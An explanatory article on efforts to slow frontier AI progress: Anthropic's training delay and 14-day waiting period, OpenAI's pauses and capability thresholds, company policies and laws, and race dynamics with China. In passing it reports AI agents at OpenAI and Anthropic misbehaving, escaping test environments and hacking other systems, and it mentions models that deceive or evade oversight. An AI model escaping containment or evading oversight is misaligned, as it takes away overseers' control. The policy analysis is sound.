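Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. KSL notes that this arrangement is separate from METR's assessment of the company's pace. One of the evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. An evaluator with that much money at stake may hesitate to publish bad news. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators access to everything an employee can see, because both have trade secrets to protect.

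Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the delay helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Smaller research projects continued in the meantime.

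Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a setback, but it doesn't by itself change the rate of progress after January.

A second measure might slow the process. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. During the wait, it may still use the model for safety and security research once it has judged this safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

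The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six 90-day waits would total almost a year and a half.

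Even those totals exaggerate the slowdown, because the company can go on working with its previous model. What it loses is the extra speed that the new one would have provided:

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Progress lost in a 14-day wait | Progress lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

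A waiting period therefore delays research little while models improve gradually. It delays research much more if one model suddenly makes the work far faster, which is also when people would most need time to examine that model. The wait also limits the speed of the feedback loop. If each generation has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Training time already keeps the number well below 26, so the present rule mainly gives Anthropic's researchers two weeks to study a model before it starts work on its successor.

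OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks after its agents misbehaved, and in September its largest planned training run was on hold until new safeguards were ready. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company says its pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

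On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass people in intelligence and raise the limit as safety measures improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first safeguards would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity and will publish its own figures. But because perplexity doesn't reflect training after pretraining, a company could make its models much better at research without approaching the next threshold.

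### What company policies require

Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies on automated research. Anthropic's current threshold for dramatic acceleration is roughly a doubling of its earlier pace because of automation. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at a year in which effective compute grew as much as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Passing that threshold would have required security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. Anthropic also expected to need a written case that it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own.

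Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra disagree about whether the company has already passed its current threshold, and Anthropic makes the official judgement itself.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. An internal OpenAI poll about working with such an engineer suggests that the company's models have reached this level or are close to it.

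The "Critical" threshold is full automation of AI research. A model would meet it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

The two companies' thresholds differ widely. A company that sped up fourfold would be well past Anthropic's threshold, but could continue under OpenAI's as long as its models were not yet superhuman researchers. Either company can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did with its baseline.

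### What the law covers

Laws would be harder to rewrite, but most AI law covers products offered to the public, and a model can speed up research for months before anyone outside the company uses it.

| Law | Main requirements or powers | Does it cover models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Companies voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release | Apparently not, if the company has no plan to release them |
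| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Probably, because it resembles California's law |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Probably, for the same reason |
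| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers | Disputed |

The US government has already gone beyond its voluntary scheme. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This shows that officials can act quickly when they want to, but the models involved were ones Anthropic had already released.

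California's law goes furthest in regulating how companies use AI internally. Companies' safety frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and companies must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. But each company writes its own framework. Zvi points out that Anthropic has one document for the California law and a separate policy that it treats as its real one. The law may therefore not bind Anthropic to the thresholds in that policy.

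Reuters reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because agents at both companies escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and therefore such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could act against a dangerous product but not against the research that led to it.

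None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models, but Amodei's November proposals would. Companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a leading model and when they start using it internally, and regulators could block either step. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Control of Congress changes in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions, but the president, who has rejected a slowdown, would still have to sign a bill.

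### The arguments about slowing down

The main argument for slowing down is that testing, safety research and lawmaking all take time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He saw little point in the pause proposed in 2023 because researchers would have learned little from studying the models of that time. Unlike today's models, those could not deceive people or act coherently on their own.

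The same reasoning can be used against him. The most dangerous faults may appear only in models more capable than today's. If so, a year spent studying current models would teach researchers less than he hopes. This objection is stronger against a single long pause than against waiting periods, which give researchers some time with every new generation.

Opponents reply that rivals would use the time to catch up. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a six-week delay would cut the lead by about a fifth, and a year's halt could eliminate it. But a follower may also slow down when it has fewer discoveries to copy.

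The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of this problem from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two competitors choose whether to race, depending on the gap between them, the value of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize. Sometimes both prefer to pause, and sometimes both race. They may both want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei's essay assumes that China would sprint, which is why he combines a slowdown with export controls. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect.

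Export controls could still keep a determined follower from catching up. But on this account, persuading China's leaders that the danger is real would do more than controls to bring about an agreement, and controls could make them harder to persuade. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global governance. The United States and China have since taken a small step towards sharing evidence, with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

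Any agreement also has to be verifiable. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere left out underground ones, because other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei's precedent for a limit on self-improvement is the Cold War agreements that capped missile numbers. Satellites could count missiles, but they cannot show whether a data centre is training a successor model or answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could find out, which is the best argument for starting with them. American companies have agreed to admit some, but China's government has given no sign that it would.

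A slowdown would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. How much harm a delay would do depends on how quickly people put new capabilities to use. In the earlier example of a capability that takes 26 years to change how most firms work, halving the speed of research would add only two years. Someone who expects AI to run its own drug research within a few years would expect a delay to do much more harm, but would probably also see more danger in going fast.

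Critics on the right suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. The American Conservative argues that joint limits would create a cartel and that only large companies could afford to follow the rules. The framework Anthropic proposed in June partly addresses the concern about smaller companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so a start-up would be exempt. The cartel objection is harder to answer, because competition law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. A government limit would avoid this problem and would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

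### Policies that suit more than one future

Governments may have to act before they know whether research will keep accelerating, so Sarma and colleagues at RAND looked for policies that would work well under several trajectories. They found that no leading company or major hardware supplier systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements came from AI's ideas.

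Requiring those three figures would make sense in any of the futures that experts expect. They would give governments some warning if research is about to speed up sharply, and would show that stricter rules are unnecessary if it is about to run into limits. Protecting research agents from tampering is also worthwhile however fast research moves.

A waiting period before new models do research also adapts to circumstances, since it slows progress little unless a new model is much better at research than the old one. A fixed limit on computing power would be riskier, because it would hold back useful work if the acceleration faded by itself and might not prevent an explosion driven by better software.

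### Local opposition to data centres

A limit of that kind may arise without anyone planning it. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents object mostly to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

On Kwa's assumptions, a millionfold increase in effective compute takes about 5.4 years. If opposition cut the yearly growth of computing power from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold and software kept improving at the same rate, the same increase would take roughly 6.6 years. The delay would be longer if software progress depends on running more experiments, and shorter if companies built their data centres in places with less opposition.

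Voters who block a data centre can't limit the effect to research on more capable models. Safety teams and ordinary customers would also lose computing power, and companies might protect the researchers building more capable models first. Existing chips would keep running automated AI researchers, and developers in other countries could keep building.
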